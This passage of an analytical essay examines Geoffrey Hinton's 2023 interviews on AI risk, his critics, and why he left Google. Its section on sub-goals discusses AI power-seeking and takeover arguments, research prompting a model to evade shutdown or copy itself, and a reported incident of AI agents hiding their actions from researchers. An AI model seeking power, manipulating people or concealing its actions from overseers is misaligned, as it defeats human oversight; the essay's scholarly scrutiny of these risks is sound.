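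Her account of Hinton's silence is largely accurate, though he did object in private. When more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's military work in 2018, he did not sign it but raised his objection privately with Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google. The story comes from *Why 'godfather' of AI Geoffrey Hinton quit Google to speak out* (2023), a Financial Times profile that appeared in The Irish Times. In it, Hinton's friend Yoshua Bengio said Hinton was too loyal to criticise an employer in public. Speaking privately to a founder may well achieve more than signing a letter, but few employees can do it, and it does nothing to protect colleagues who have already spoken out.

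Other critics had similar complaints, though most were reacting to the week's coverage as a whole. Mitchell told O'Brien that she was upset Hinton had not used his decade of influence at Google to speak out, especially after Gebru's exit. She called it "a privilege" that he could skip over discrimination, hate speech and non-consensual pornography to worry about "something farther off". Thalen's Daily Dot article, *Google's ex-AI chief praised for speaking out*, reported that Whittaker had written on Twitter that women "rang the AI alarm years ago" and suffered for it. It also quotes a Twitter user who believed Hinton's concerns were "the very same" as those of Gebru's team. That is an exaggeration. Their paper was not about machines taking control, so on this point Hinton was fair to call their concerns "rather different" from his.

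In *Warnings from AI's 'godfather' should have come sooner*, the columnist Parmy Olson asked why Hinton had waited. Olson cites a 2015 New Yorker article in which he talked about politicians using AI to terrorise people and admitted that he carried on because "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He therefore knew about the risk of misuse eight years before he resigned. But he said he had believed until very recently that the existential threat was a long way off, so he could hardly have warned about it in 2015. Hinton declined to answer Olson's questions and did not respond to Fast Company.

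Two answers after Tapper had called Gebru a whistleblower, Hinton said that he himself wanted to "sort of blow the whistle". An opinion piece in West Hawaii Today (2023) objected that "this looks nothing like whistle-blowing" and said that he should tell the public what was happening inside Google. A whistleblower normally reveals something that an organisation wants to hide, but Hinton revealed nothing of the kind and spoke only well of the company's conduct. His "sort of" suggests that he knew the phrase did not quite fit.

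Later in May, Gebru told The Guardian that talk of AI wiping out humanity "ascribes agency to a tool rather than the humans building the tool" (*'There was all sorts of toxic behaviour'*, 2023). She argued that such talk lets companies blame the technology for what they have chosen to build, and she found it "extremely distracting" from harms that were already happening. Long before ChatGPT, she had written in a Facebook post that she was not worried about machines taking over the world but about "groupthink, insularity and arrogance in the AI community".

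Hinton eventually responded to Rolling Stone in August. Gebru had told the magazine that he was nowhere to be seen when Google fired her. Hinton said he had had no interactions with her at Google and had decided not to comment publicly on her firing because colleagues he knew well and trusted had conflicting views of it. This answered Tapper's question more directly than his reply on air. Rolling Stone India also printed his response when the magazine asked whether he stood by his CNN remark. He said he did, and that digital intelligence replacing people as "the apex intelligence" was a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. He added that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently", which he had not said on CNN in May.

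## The longer interviews on public television

Geoff Bennett and Hari Sreenivasan each asked Hinton eleven questions, but Sreenivasan's interview was twice as long, so Hinton could give longer answers. In each, he set out part of an argument that he had only hinted at on CNN. He argued that digital networks may already learn better than brains, so they may soon be smarter than people. A smarter system, he said, would have a reason to take control whatever goal people gave it, and could manipulate them into letting it. He told Sreenivasan, but not Bennett, how copies of a network share what they learn. Of the two, he explained only to Bennett why a machine would seek power.

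### Digital and biological learning

Hinton had expected for about 50 years that computers would learn better the more closely they imitated the brain. On Amanpour and Company he gave three reasons for changing his mind. A year or two earlier, a Google chatbot called PaLM had explained to him why jokes were funny, which was his private test of whether such systems understood anything. Chatbots also knew thousands of times more than any person, although they had far fewer connections than a brain. Finally, a couple of months before the interview, he had become convinced that the brain's way of learning was worse because brains cannot exchange information quickly.

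The second reason is how much knowledge a chatbot stores in each connection. If it has a trillion connections to the brain's 100 trillion but holds a thousand times as much knowledge as a person, each of its connections stores 100,000 times as much as one in the brain. In the NewsHour transcript published by Bennett and Cuevas, Hinton says this suggests "a better learning algorithm than what the brain has got".

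These figures are rough. The brain figure is a common estimate, and Joshua Rothman's New Yorker profile of Hinton, which Chip Scanlan annotated for Nieman Storyboard, also gives "a hundred trillion connections or more", among some 80 billion neurons. OpenAI had not published the size of GPT-4, so the figure of a trillion was a guess, and nobody had measured how much a chatbot or a person knows. Even if one of these numbers were wrong by a factor of ten, the gap would still be very large.

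A more serious difficulty is that a synapse, the junction between two neurons, is more complex than a weight. A weight is a single number that stays the same once training ends. A synapse's effect depends on how recently it was active, which chemicals surround it and where it sits on the receiving cell, so imitating one might take several weights. Many of the brain's connections also serve sight, movement and breathing, which a chatbot doesn't need.

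Hinton's comparison also leaves out how much each learner has read. Someone who read for eight hours a day at 250 words a minute would get through about three billion words in 70 years. A trillion words, a realistic amount of training text for a large model in 2023, would take that reader more than 300 lifetimes. People therefore learn far more from each word. They have many connections for little experience, about 45,000 for every second of a 70-year life, whereas a language model has to store what it learns from an enormous amount of text in relatively few connections. Hinton's figures show that backpropagation is very good at storing knowledge compactly, but not that it would learn more than a brain from the same experience.

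He has since argued that models may not need much more data. At a conference in New York in May 2026, he said that a model could reason its way to a conclusion that contradicts something it already believes, then learn from the inconsistency without reading anything new (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*).

Hinton told Bennett that the brain is also much more energy-efficient. It runs on 30 watts, while training a model takes something like a megawatt. At those rates, a brain uses as much energy in its first 20 years as the training computers use in a little over five hours.

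Hinton's argument about copies, which he had also made to the BBC, is stronger because it does not depend on comparing weights with synapses. Each copy trains on different text and calculates how to change every connection strength to reduce its own errors. Suppose three copies calculate changes of +0.04, −0.01 and +0.03 for a connection with a strength of 0.50. The average is +0.02, so all three set the strength to 0.52. The copies remain identical, and each has now learned from the text the others trained on.

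Hinton told Sreenivasan that the copies do this "just by copying the weight". Taken literally, that would not work, because a copy that took on another's weights would lose what it had just learned. The abstract of a lecture he gave in Cambridge two weeks later, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), gives a more exact description, in which the copies average their weight changes.

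People cannot do the same, because every brain is wired differently and one person's connection strengths would be useless in another's. They have to use sentences, which Hinton said carry hundreds of bits a second, compared with trillions for the machines. At a hundred bits a second, passing on a trillion weights of 16 bits each would take about 5,000 years. But comparing speeds exaggerates the machines' advantage. Weights take far more bits to convey a fact than a sentence does, because a sentence can rely on what the listener already knows. In the abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, Hinton claims that digital networks are "millions of times more efficient" than people at sharing information, whereas the speeds he gave Sreenivasan imply a factor of about ten billion.

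In the Cambridge abstract, Hinton also connects copying with energy. A computer that runs the same program as thousands of others must be made precisely and uses a lot of power. An analogue device that needs less precision and power could learn by using the quirks of its own hardware, but its knowledge would die with it, which is why Hinton calls this kind of computation "mortal". He concludes that digital computation is "probably far better at acquiring knowledge" than the biological kind and "may soon be much more intelligent than us". His argument supports the first claim fairly well but is not enough to establish the second, since a system that knows more than anyone may still reason badly, as Hinton had said of GPT-4 on the BBC.

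Sreenivasan raised a more basic doubt, that chatbots are only a kind of autocomplete. Hinton replied that to do autocomplete really well, a system has to understand what someone is saying. He illustrated this kind of understanding with a choice between two claims that make no biological sense, that all cats are female and all dogs are male, or the reverse. Most people find the first more natural, he said, because the pattern of activity that represents "cat" in their heads is more like the one for "woman" than the one for "man". Language models learn such patterns too, so they have something like intuition without following rules of logic. The example is a good one, but it also shows a network absorbing a stereotype from what people write, one of the dangers Timnit Gebru and her colleagues had described in the paper they wrote at Google.

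The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus still rejects this account of understanding. After the New York conference, he wrote that researchers were creating "interactive fiction" that predicts the language of real beings, and that Hinton "should know better". Part of his objection concerns whether a model experiences anything. Both PBS interviewers also raised consciousness or sentience, and Hinton told each of them that it only confused the issue.

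### Sub-goals

Bennett asked why an AI would want to manipulate people. Hinton answered that someone who wants to get to the airport creates a sub-goal of getting a taxi. An AI that can create its own sub-goals, he said, will quickly notice one that helps with almost everything else: "get more control, get more power". Even if people gave it "a perfectly reasonable goal", it might decide to get a lot more power first. This scenario did not require a dictator, unlike the nightmare scenario he had described to the BBC.

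Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence, and it is older than chatbots. Alexander Turner and colleagues gave it a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). In a simple example, a robot stands between two doors, one leading to a single room and the other to a corridor with three rooms. If it is equally likely to want any of the four rooms, the corridor is the right choice for three goals out of four. Someone who doesn't know the robot's goal should therefore expect it to keep more options open. There are exceptions, including a case Turner and colleagues worked out in which one move had a higher expected best reward than another (3/4 versus 2/3) but was less likely to be the best move.

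Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that agents will therefore pursue it. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. An argument for catastrophe must also show that an agent would want power so much that it would disempower all of humanity to get it. The objection applies directly to Hinton's example, because nearly all travellers who are late for a flight call a taxi, even though stealing a car might get them to the airport sooner.

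Hinton's argument therefore needs another premise, that an AI might care about little besides its goal. He came close to stating it when Bennett asked whether the problem was the technology or the people behind it. He replied that many of the organisations developing AI were defence departments, which would not necessarily make "be nice to people" the first rule. He stated the premise outright in September 2026, when he said that the systems' "main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them" (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). His example was an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent one might decide to get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world.

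That concedes part of Thorstad's case. Thorstad asked the chatbot GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. But a refusal in conversation is weak evidence of what a system would do with a real task and access to real computers. Hinton pointed to a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents, instructed to find a way to exploit a software flaw, worked together and hid their actions from researchers. Much as Hinton predicted, they had adopted intermediate aims that nobody wanted them to have, though they did so to complete a narrow task and not to gain control over humanity.

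Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a weaker version of the idea. He finds "at least an element of truth" in it, but shows that it is often impossible to say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. A large sum of money might be worth more than a secret to one agent and less to another. The idea predicts behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. This helps Hinton's argument, which was about systems much smarter than people, but makes it less informative about the chatbots his audience was using.

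Researchers have begun to test whether training makes power-seeking more common. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave the same 76 tasks to 16 successive versions of OLMo-3, a small language model. The tasks invited it to evade shutdown, copy itself or hide unwanted behaviour, among other things, and a second model judged whether its answers contained that kind of reasoning. The judge found it in 19 answers before reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for correct answers in subjects like mathematics. The number rose to 35 early in that stage and fell to 9 by the end. Training the model to reach goals therefore did not steadily make it more power-seeking, at least in what it wrote. The evidence is weak because the study tested one small model, which only answered questions, and two judges agreed on only 55% of the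 answers at the peak.

### Peas or cauliflower

Hinton's argument also requires that a machine seeking power be able to get it. He told Bennett to imagine asking a two-year-old whether it wants the peas or the cauliflower. The child does not realise that it could refuse both. He thought a much smarter AI could set up people's choices in the same way, and they "might not have a clue what's going on". He added that it is possible to invade a building in Washington without going there, by manipulating people, evidently referring to the January 2021 attack on the Capitol.

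Experiments since then support the claim that AI can be very persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), conversations with chatbots moved political opinions by an average of 0.203 scale points, compared with 0.135 for a video of a human advocate lasting less than a minute. The comparison somewhat favored the chatbots, because a conversation has obvious advantages over such a short video. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) used a harder test, with opponents who included four world champions in competitive debating, and AI was still more persuasive.

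Hinton's assumption that persuasiveness grows with intelligence is less certain. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made models up to 27% more persuasive. Making models larger had less effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, which fits Hinton's worry about manipulation fairly well. But changing someone's mind about a policy is much easier than getting them to hand over control of a power station, and nobody has tested persuasion across an intelligence gap like the one between an adult and a two-year-old.

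### The pause letter

In May, interviewers repeatedly asked Hinton about the pause letter and whether people should stop developing AI. His answers were consistent, but his reasons varied. The table includes his remarks at EmTech Digital, taken from Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*.

| Date in May 2023 | Where | Hinton's reasons against stopping or pausing |
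|---|---|---|
| 1 | BBC | In the shorter term AI will bring more benefits than risks, and China would get a big lead |
| 2 | CNN | People in China would not stop, and it is very hard to verify whether anyone has |
| 3 | EmTech Digital | Stopping might be rational, but companies and countries compete, so it is naive to expect it |
| 5 | PBS NewsHour | Stopping would be a big mistake, because AI has so many good uses |
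| 9 | Amanpour and Company | A pause is completely unrealistic, because AI is too useful for anyone to stop it |

Some of these reasons imply that a pause would be bad, and others that it would be good but impossible. Hinton moved between the two positions within days. At EmTech he said that stopping might be rational, and on NewsHour that it would be a big mistake. His argument from benefits is weak against the letter. He cited better solar panels, flood forecasts and an AI family doctor that had seen a few hundred million patients, but six months without models more powerful than GPT-4 would have delayed few of these. His point about verification on CNN was much stronger, because a laboratory can train a model without outsiders noticing. The letter called for a verifiable pause, but verifying one in a rival country would have required that country to let inspectors in.

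Hinton told Sreenivasan that the letter was perhaps "a sensible way of getting media attention", but that its request was not sensible.

In October 2025 he signed a much stronger appeal. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and controllable, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Future of Life Institute, which had also organised the pause letter, counted almost 65,000 signatures. A ban on superintelligence would still allow medical and scientific uses, which answers the objection he had made on public television. It would not solve the problems of China or verification, so he had either become more hopeful about those or decided that the danger justified asking for a ban anyway.

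### Resources for control

Hinton wanted much more work on keeping AI under control, rather than a pause. He told Bennett that people should put "more or less equal resources" into making AI more powerful and into controlling it and limiting its side effects. He told Sreenivasan that about 99% of the money was going into development and 1% into addressing the dangers, and that the split should be more like 50-50. An even split would require spending on the dangers to grow fifty-fold if total spending stayed the same, or ninety-nine-fold if companies did not cut development spending at all.

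The 99% was clearly an impression, and an accurate figure would be hard to calculate. Training a chatbot not to insult its users makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could reach 50% partly by relabelling what it already did. Hinton was more specific about who should do the work. He wanted developers to run "lots of little experiments" on their systems before the systems were out of control, because anyone who has written a program knows how quickly a test exposes a mistaken idea. He did not think philosophers could settle the matter by speculating.

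This meant relying on the companies, which he told Sreenivasan had a better chance than governments of keeping control of a superintelligence. By September 2026, he wanted governments to have independent evaluators test the models, as American regulators do with medicines. Ma reports that he told The Atlantic that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes.

Hinton did not claim to know whether any of this would be enough. He told Sreenivasan that looking into the future is like looking into fog, where one can see clearly for 100 yards but see nothing at 200. He put that limit at about five years. He said it was possible that nobody would ever be able to control a superintelligence and that humanity was "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence".

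### Cooperation with China

Hinton was most hopeful about international cooperation. On CNN he had said that the United States and China "might" be able to agree, because everyone would lose if machines took over, just as everyone would lose a nuclear war. He repeated the comparison in his interview with Bennett. A few days later he told Sreenivasan that "we will get collaboration between all the companies and all the countries". He pointed out that enemies had worked together during the Cold War to prevent a nuclear war because such a war was in nobody's interest.

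The Soviet Union and the United States had also built tens of thousands of warheads first. The comparison shows that rivals can share an interest in survival, but both countries knew what the weapons did and could count many of each other's missiles from satellites. No government knows when an AI system would become able to take control, and each may believe it can safely get a little further ahead. Hinton's own case against the pause is also in tension with a treaty. If nobody can verify that China has stopped training large models, it is hard to see how anyone would verify compliance with a treaty that limits them.

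Hinton did not address this, though he could have separated limits on development from research on control. A country that learns how to control a superintelligence has a strong reason to tell its rivals, because it would suffer too if theirs escaped. Sharing that research requires much less inspection than limiting development. Hinton was still pressing for an international arrangement in October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reports that he, Yoshua Bengio and hundreds of other scientists asked for an international body that would set containment standards for AI models capable of hacking and record any failures.

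### Prison for unlabelled fakes

On Tuesday Hinton had told Jake Tapper that he was no expert on regulation. A week later he told Sreenivasan that governments should treat fake videos, voices and images like counterfeit money. Anyone who made a video with AI and did not say so would go to jail for ten years. Knowingly passing on a fake banknote is also a crime, and the same could apply to knowingly sharing a fake video. He said that Senator Bernie Sanders had liked the idea when they spoke the week before.

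The comparison with money has its limits. A counterfeit note is always a fraud, but a video made with AI may be a cartoon or an advertisement, so the crime would be failing to label it. Police can also trace a forger's press more easily than a file from an anonymous account abroad. Sreenivasan pointed out another difference, that governments and banks all lose when people stop trusting money. Hinton agreed that this was a problem, because "some politicians would like to lose democracy". He thought this set fakes apart from the existential threat, since governments may want to use fakes against each other or their own voters, but none of them wants machines to take over.

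### Whether the warning distracts from present harms

Bennett raised the objection critics had been making all week, that Hinton's "dystopian future" distracts from immediate risks such as misinformation, fraud and discrimination. Hinton said that he did not want to distract from those risks, that they were very important and that people should work on them too. He just wanted to "add this other existential threat", partly because he thought countries could cooperate on it. This was more generous than his remark on CNN that Gebru's concerns were less "existentially serious", but it did not quite answer Bennett, who had asked about the effect of such warnings, not the intention behind them.

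Nature's editors took up the objection the following month. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that they urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The objection is a claim about cause and effect, so researchers can test at least part of it.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. Some participants saw five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw headlines about present harms or about benefits, and a control group saw none. On a five-point scale, the headlines about existential risk raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to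 cause immediate harms did not fall, and in the first experiment they rose by 0.18. The only sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and it was not reproduced in the third and largest experiment, where participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

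This is good evidence that people can worry about both things at once, at least just after reading headlines. We can learn little from it about newspapers, funders and legislators, who have to choose what to spend time and money on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, makes the same point about the study. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions whether the effect exists at the institutional level either. For instance, critics often say that talk of catastrophe feeds hype and investment, but ChatGPT may have caused both the talk and the investment.

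Hinton may also have been wrong about how well his warning would move people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, while nearer harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health raise more concern. Some of the researchers work for organisations that campaign on AI, so they have a practical interest in finding out which messages work.

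A television interview also may not have time to cover every risk that concerns the guest. In his second answer to Bennett, Hinton listed fake news, polarisation and unemployment, mentioned "bias and discrimination and so on" as risks that many other people talk about, and said he wanted to talk about a different one. Bennett did not come back to present harms until his ninth question, and Hinton spent two sentences on them before returning to the existential threat.

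## Why he left Google, and how the programmes explained it

News reports gave three explanations for Hinton's departure: he wanted to criticise Google, he wanted to talk about AI without considering the effect on Google, or he was 75 and ready to retire. More than one can be true, but they imply different things about the company. If he left to criticise Google, he presumably thought it had done something wrong. He could have left to speak freely even if he thought it had behaved well, and retiring would imply nothing about Google.

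### The Times article and the tweet

Metz wrote in the Times that Hinton had quit so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. Parts of the article suggested a protest, though Metz did not call it one. He reported that Hinton had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit, which suggests that Hinton had criticisms to make. He also reported Hinton's view that Google had been a "proper steward" of AI until the previous year. According to the summary in Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google*, things changed when Microsoft's new version of Bing threatened Google's main business and Google began a "code red" response. A reader could easily conclude that Google had stopped being a proper steward and that Hinton had left for that reason.

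Hinton objected on Twitter the same day, writing that Metz "implies that I left Google so that I could criticize Google". He said he had left to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and that Google had "acted very responsibly". He disputed only the implication about his motive, though Hypebeast described him as refuting parts of the article. Hinton did not accuse Metz of misquoting him or take back the remark about stewardship.

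That remark seems to conflict with the tweet, but Hinton's interview with Lazarus the same day helps to reconcile them. Hinton said that Google had long had chatbots and had behaved very responsibly by not releasing them, but that a company can hold back only while it is the leader. Once OpenAI had given ChatGPT to Microsoft, Google "had to put these things out there". So he thought Google's conduct had changed, but he blamed Microsoft. This was generous to Google, which could have kept Bard to itself and accepted the loss of business, but released it in March 2023. Hinton's praise applies mainly to what Google did before the race began.

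The difference between speaking freely and criticising Google is also smaller than the tweet suggests. Hinton was worried about a race between technology companies, and Google was one of the main competitors. He could hardly discuss the race without saying something about his employer, so he needed to be free to criticise Google even if he had no wish to, and he criticised it very little in the interviews that followed.

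Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, responded for the company in a statement to CNN. He credited Hinton with "foundational breakthroughs in AI" and expressed appreciation for his decade at Google. He added that the company remained "committed to a responsible approach to AI" and was learning to understand emerging risks "while also innovating boldly". He did not discuss why Hinton had left. The BBC printed only the lines about responsibility, which made them look like a reply to an accusation.

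Drawing on Hinton's tweet, CNN wrote that he had left to speak freely, "rather than because of a desire to criticize Google specifically". DW also reported his denial that he had left to criticize the company. Popular Science's *'Godfather of AI' quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* combined the two explanations with the statement that he had quit "to more freely criticize the industry he helped create", of which Google was a large part.

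According to a commentary for the IET, a professional body for engineers, many people at first took Hinton's departure as "side-eye aimed at his employer". The commentary contrasted his case with those of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. The contrast is fair, since both women's departures followed disputes with Google, whereas Hinton gave notice and left on good terms.

### What the programmes told viewers in May

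Jake Tapper described Hinton's departure four times in an hour, each time slightly differently. He opened the programme by saying that Hinton had left Google "just so he could speak freely" about the dangers of AI, according to CNN's transcript. Before an advertising break, he told viewers they would hear "why he quit his job at Google to be here today". He then introduced Hinton as having resigned to speak more freely, and began his first question by saying that Hinton had left "in part" to focus solely on his concerns.

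Unlike "just so", "in part" allows for other reasons. Tapper did not say what those reasons were and, despite his promise, never asked Hinton why he had left. Hinton did not comment on Tapper's description of the resignation, though he corrected him about Gebru two answers later.

The BBC was the only one of the four broadcasters in May to report that Hinton's age was a reason for his leaving. It wrote that he "accepted that his age had played into his decision", then quoted him: "I'm 75, so it's time to retire." The quotation is a plain statement of fact, although the word "accepted" makes it sound like a concession. Hinton also told the BBC that he wanted to say some good things about Google, which would be "more credible if I don't work for Google". This is unlikely to have been enough to make him leave, but it is very hard to reconcile with a wish to attack the company.

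Hinton gave Lazarus a fuller explanation that day. He called his reasons "complicated" and began with his age, saying he was finding technical work harder because it meant remembering "all sorts of fine details". He then said that he wanted to tell the public how responsible Google had been "so far", and then that he disliked censoring himself. Retirement was clearly part of his explanation from the day the news broke, though he was not necessarily listing his reasons in order of importance.

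On PBS NewsHour, Geoff Bennett said that Hinton had quit Google "over his worries about the future of A.I." This made the departure sound more like a protest than Tapper's wording did, because people who quit a job over something usually object to what their employer is doing. Bennett then asked what Hinton could say now that he could not express freely at Google. In the transcript by Bennett and Cuevas, Hinton replies that he had been able to express it there, but that anyone who works for a company will "tend to self-censor" and think about the effect on the company.

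Later in the interview, Hinton said that he had "gone public" to attract more resources and more creative scientists to the problem. This was his reason for giving interviews, and it would have applied even if he had stayed at Google. Much of the coverage treated leaving the company and speaking publicly as a single decision.

Hinton had warned about AI while he worked for Google. CNN quotes a 2021 commencement address at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay in which he said that AI would transform society and that not all the effects would be good. He found lethal autonomous weapons "much more terrifying than the prospect of robots taking over", and he then thought a takeover was a very long way off. He was still at Google when he discussed the risk of extinction on CBS in March 2023.

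These examples support what he told Bennett, but leaving may still have made a difference. Google was not selling autonomous weapons to the public, but it had just released a chatbot. If one of its vice presidents had spent a week on television warning that such systems might lead to machines taking control, many of the headlines would have been about Google.

Christiane Amanpour told viewers that Hinton had quit "to speak freely and to raise awareness of the risks". When Hari Sreenivasan asked what he could say now that he could not have said a few months earlier, he replied, "Not much, really." He then explained self-censorship as a matter of honesty, because he thought it wrong to take a company's money and completely ignore its interests. Once he stopped taking the money, he no longer had to think about what was good for Google.

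Hinton brought up the idea that Google had done something wrong, although Sreenivasan had not suggested it. In the Amanpour and Company transcript, he said that everybody wanted to "spin the story as I left Google because they were doing bad things", and called this "more or less the opposite of the truth". He repeated that his praise for Google was more credible now. But he did not mention his age, and he ended by saying that he had "just left" so that he would not have to think about the implications for Google, an explanation as incomplete as Tapper's "just so".

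Written coverage also gave mixed accounts of why he left. An AP story that Fortune (2023) published on 4 May reported that Hinton had resigned "specifically to share his concerns" about unchecked AI development. MIT Sloan, reporting on the previous day's EmTech Digital conference, wrote that he had left partly because of his age and partly because he had changed his mind about digital intelligence.

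### Ten happy years

By October, 60 Minutes was describing Hinton's departure as a retirement. According to Coconote's machine transcript of the original broadcast, the narration says that Hinton, at 75, "recently retired after what he calls 10 happy years at Google". The CBS News transcript of the updated 2024 version has nearly the same line, with his age changed to 76. The line comes in a passage about his family and career, and nothing in that transcript connects his departure with his warning.

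This wording rules out a resignation in protest, and Hinton's other statements support it. But it omits what he had told almost all his interviewers in May, that he did not feel free to speak as a Google employee. Although he was already worried about AI when he gave notice, a viewer who knew him only from 60 Minutes would have thought that he retired and then, separately, became worried.

### What Hinton has said since

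Hinton has emphasised retirement more over time. At a conference in May 2024, the journalist Nicholas Thompson asked him about the moment he left Google. Hinton began by clarifying that he had left for several reasons, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024). One was that he was 75 and had decided to retire then anyway, and another was to talk about the dangers of AI.

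At the beginning of 2023, he told Thompson, his work on low-power analogue computers convinced him that digital networks had an advantage over the brain, and he became acutely aware of the existential threat. Around March he began talking to other people who were frightened of it, and they encouraged him to go public. He then decided to leave so that he could "speak freely".

One of these people appears in the machine transcript as "Roger Gross", almost certainly Roger Grosse, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto. The Irish Times reported in May 2023 that an academic colleague had convinced Hinton to speak out, and this may have been Grosse.

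Steven Bartlett interviewed Hinton on his podcast, The Diary of a CEO, in June 2025 and asked why he had left Google. According to The Singju Post's transcript, Hinton said the main reason was that he was 75 and wanted to retire, though he had "done a very bad job of that". He had been making many more mistakes when he programmed, which annoyed him. He said only the "precise timing" of his departure had to do with speaking freely at MIT Technology Review's conference.

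Hinton also told Bartlett that Google had encouraged him to stay and do whatever he liked on AI safety. If so, he could have worked on the problem at Google but had to leave to feel comfortable talking about it. He said it "just feels wrong to me" to say things that would damage the company, even if he could get away with it. He had not been "cross with anything Google was doing", but his explanation of its conduct was less flattering than in 2023. He said Google may have held back its chatbots to protect its very good reputation, whereas OpenAI had no such reputation and could take the risk.

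Hinton also said that he had joined Google to make sure his son, who has learning difficulties, would always be provided for. That required several million dollars, which he could not earn as an academic. In 2025 he said that his children had enough money. He did not give this as a reason for leaving, but it makes an ordinary retirement easier to believe.

The podcast's opening trailer left out Hinton's main reason for leaving Google, which was that he wanted to retire. In the transcript on Metacast's *Godfather of AI*, the question of why he left is followed immediately by "so that I could talk freely at a conference", and then by how dangerous AI could be. In the full conversation, he mentioned the conference only to explain the date of his departure. Two years after he resigned, the programme's edit thus repeated the account he was trying to correct.

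*Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025) quotes him as saying that he had "always planned to retire" at 75. He said he timed his departure so that he could speak freely to the Times on 1 May. This differs slightly from what he told Bartlett, since the conference was on 3 May and Metz had interviewed him the week before the article appeared, but both accounts put the planned warning in the same few days.

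| Date | Where Hinton gave his reasons | Age or retirement | Speaking without weighing the effect on Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2023 | Twitter | Not mentioned | The only reason given |
| 1 May 2023 | BBC | "Time to retire" | Not reported |
| 1 May 2023 | Lazarus | Mentioned first | Mentioned third |
| 5 May 2023 | PBS NewsHour | Not mentioned | The only reason given |
| 9 May 2023 | Amanpour and Company | Not mentioned | The main reason given |
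| May 2024 | Digital Watch | One of several reasons | Another reason |
| June 2025 | The Singju Post | The main reason | Explains the exact timing |
| December 2025 | Zhao | Always planned | Explains the exact timing |

Hinton told the BBC and Lazarus about retirement on the first day, so he did not invent that reason afterwards, though it is more prominent in the later accounts. Still, the only evidence for the long-standing plan is his own word, and people often remember their motives as neater than they were. He also told Thompson that he decided to leave after other people had urged him to go public, which does not fit easily with the idea that the warning affected only the date.

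Hinton had turned 75 in December 2022, so a plan to retire at that age did not set a particular month. The most likely explanation is that he would have left Google fairly soon anyway, and that his fear of AI made him leave in spring 2023 and speak to the press as soon as he did.

### Why a protest made a better story

The record best supports the explanation that Hinton retired at 75 and timed his departure so that he could warn about AI without worrying about the effect on Google. No broadcaster put it quite this way, though the BBC came close, as did Tapper when he said "in part". Broadcasters who said that Hinton resigned to speak freely gave an incomplete explanation, but they had good grounds for it, because he had written much the same on Twitter. Bennett's "over his worries" is harder to defend, since it suggests an objection to Google that Hinton had already denied. Nothing he said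 publicly supports the claim that he left to criticise the company.

Hinton was famous among computer scientists, but most viewers had not heard of him. Taylor, in *T for Transformer*, observed that headline writers had to fit in an explanation of who he was so that readers would understand why his leaving mattered. A scientist leaving one of the world's largest technology companies to warn the public was national news in a way that a 75-year-old retiring after ten happy years would not have been, even one known as the "godfather of AI".

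Describing the resignation as a protest also makes the warning seem more credible, because listeners reasonably take giving up something valuable in order to speak as a sign of sincerity. If Hinton was about to retire anyway, he gave up much less than the headlines implied, perhaps only a few months of a half-time job. His sincerity is not in much doubt, but the resignation is weaker evidence of it than many viewers probably assumed. The word "protest" also implies wrongdoing inside the company, whereas Hinton said repeatedly that Google had acted responsibly.

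Some writers treated the departure itself as startling. Naughton (2023), in *Careful what you wish for*, called the news that Hinton was leaving Google to express his fears a "bombshell", although CBS had broadcast some of those fears in March. In October 2025, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025) suggested that Hinton may be even more famous for what he did in 2023, when he "left Google and began a campaign", than for his research.

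## The 60 Minutes segment, part by part

Scott Pelley's report lasts 13 minutes and 12 seconds, and Hinton is the only person he interviews. The producers chose the order of the answers, so a viewer cannot tell what Hinton said between them.

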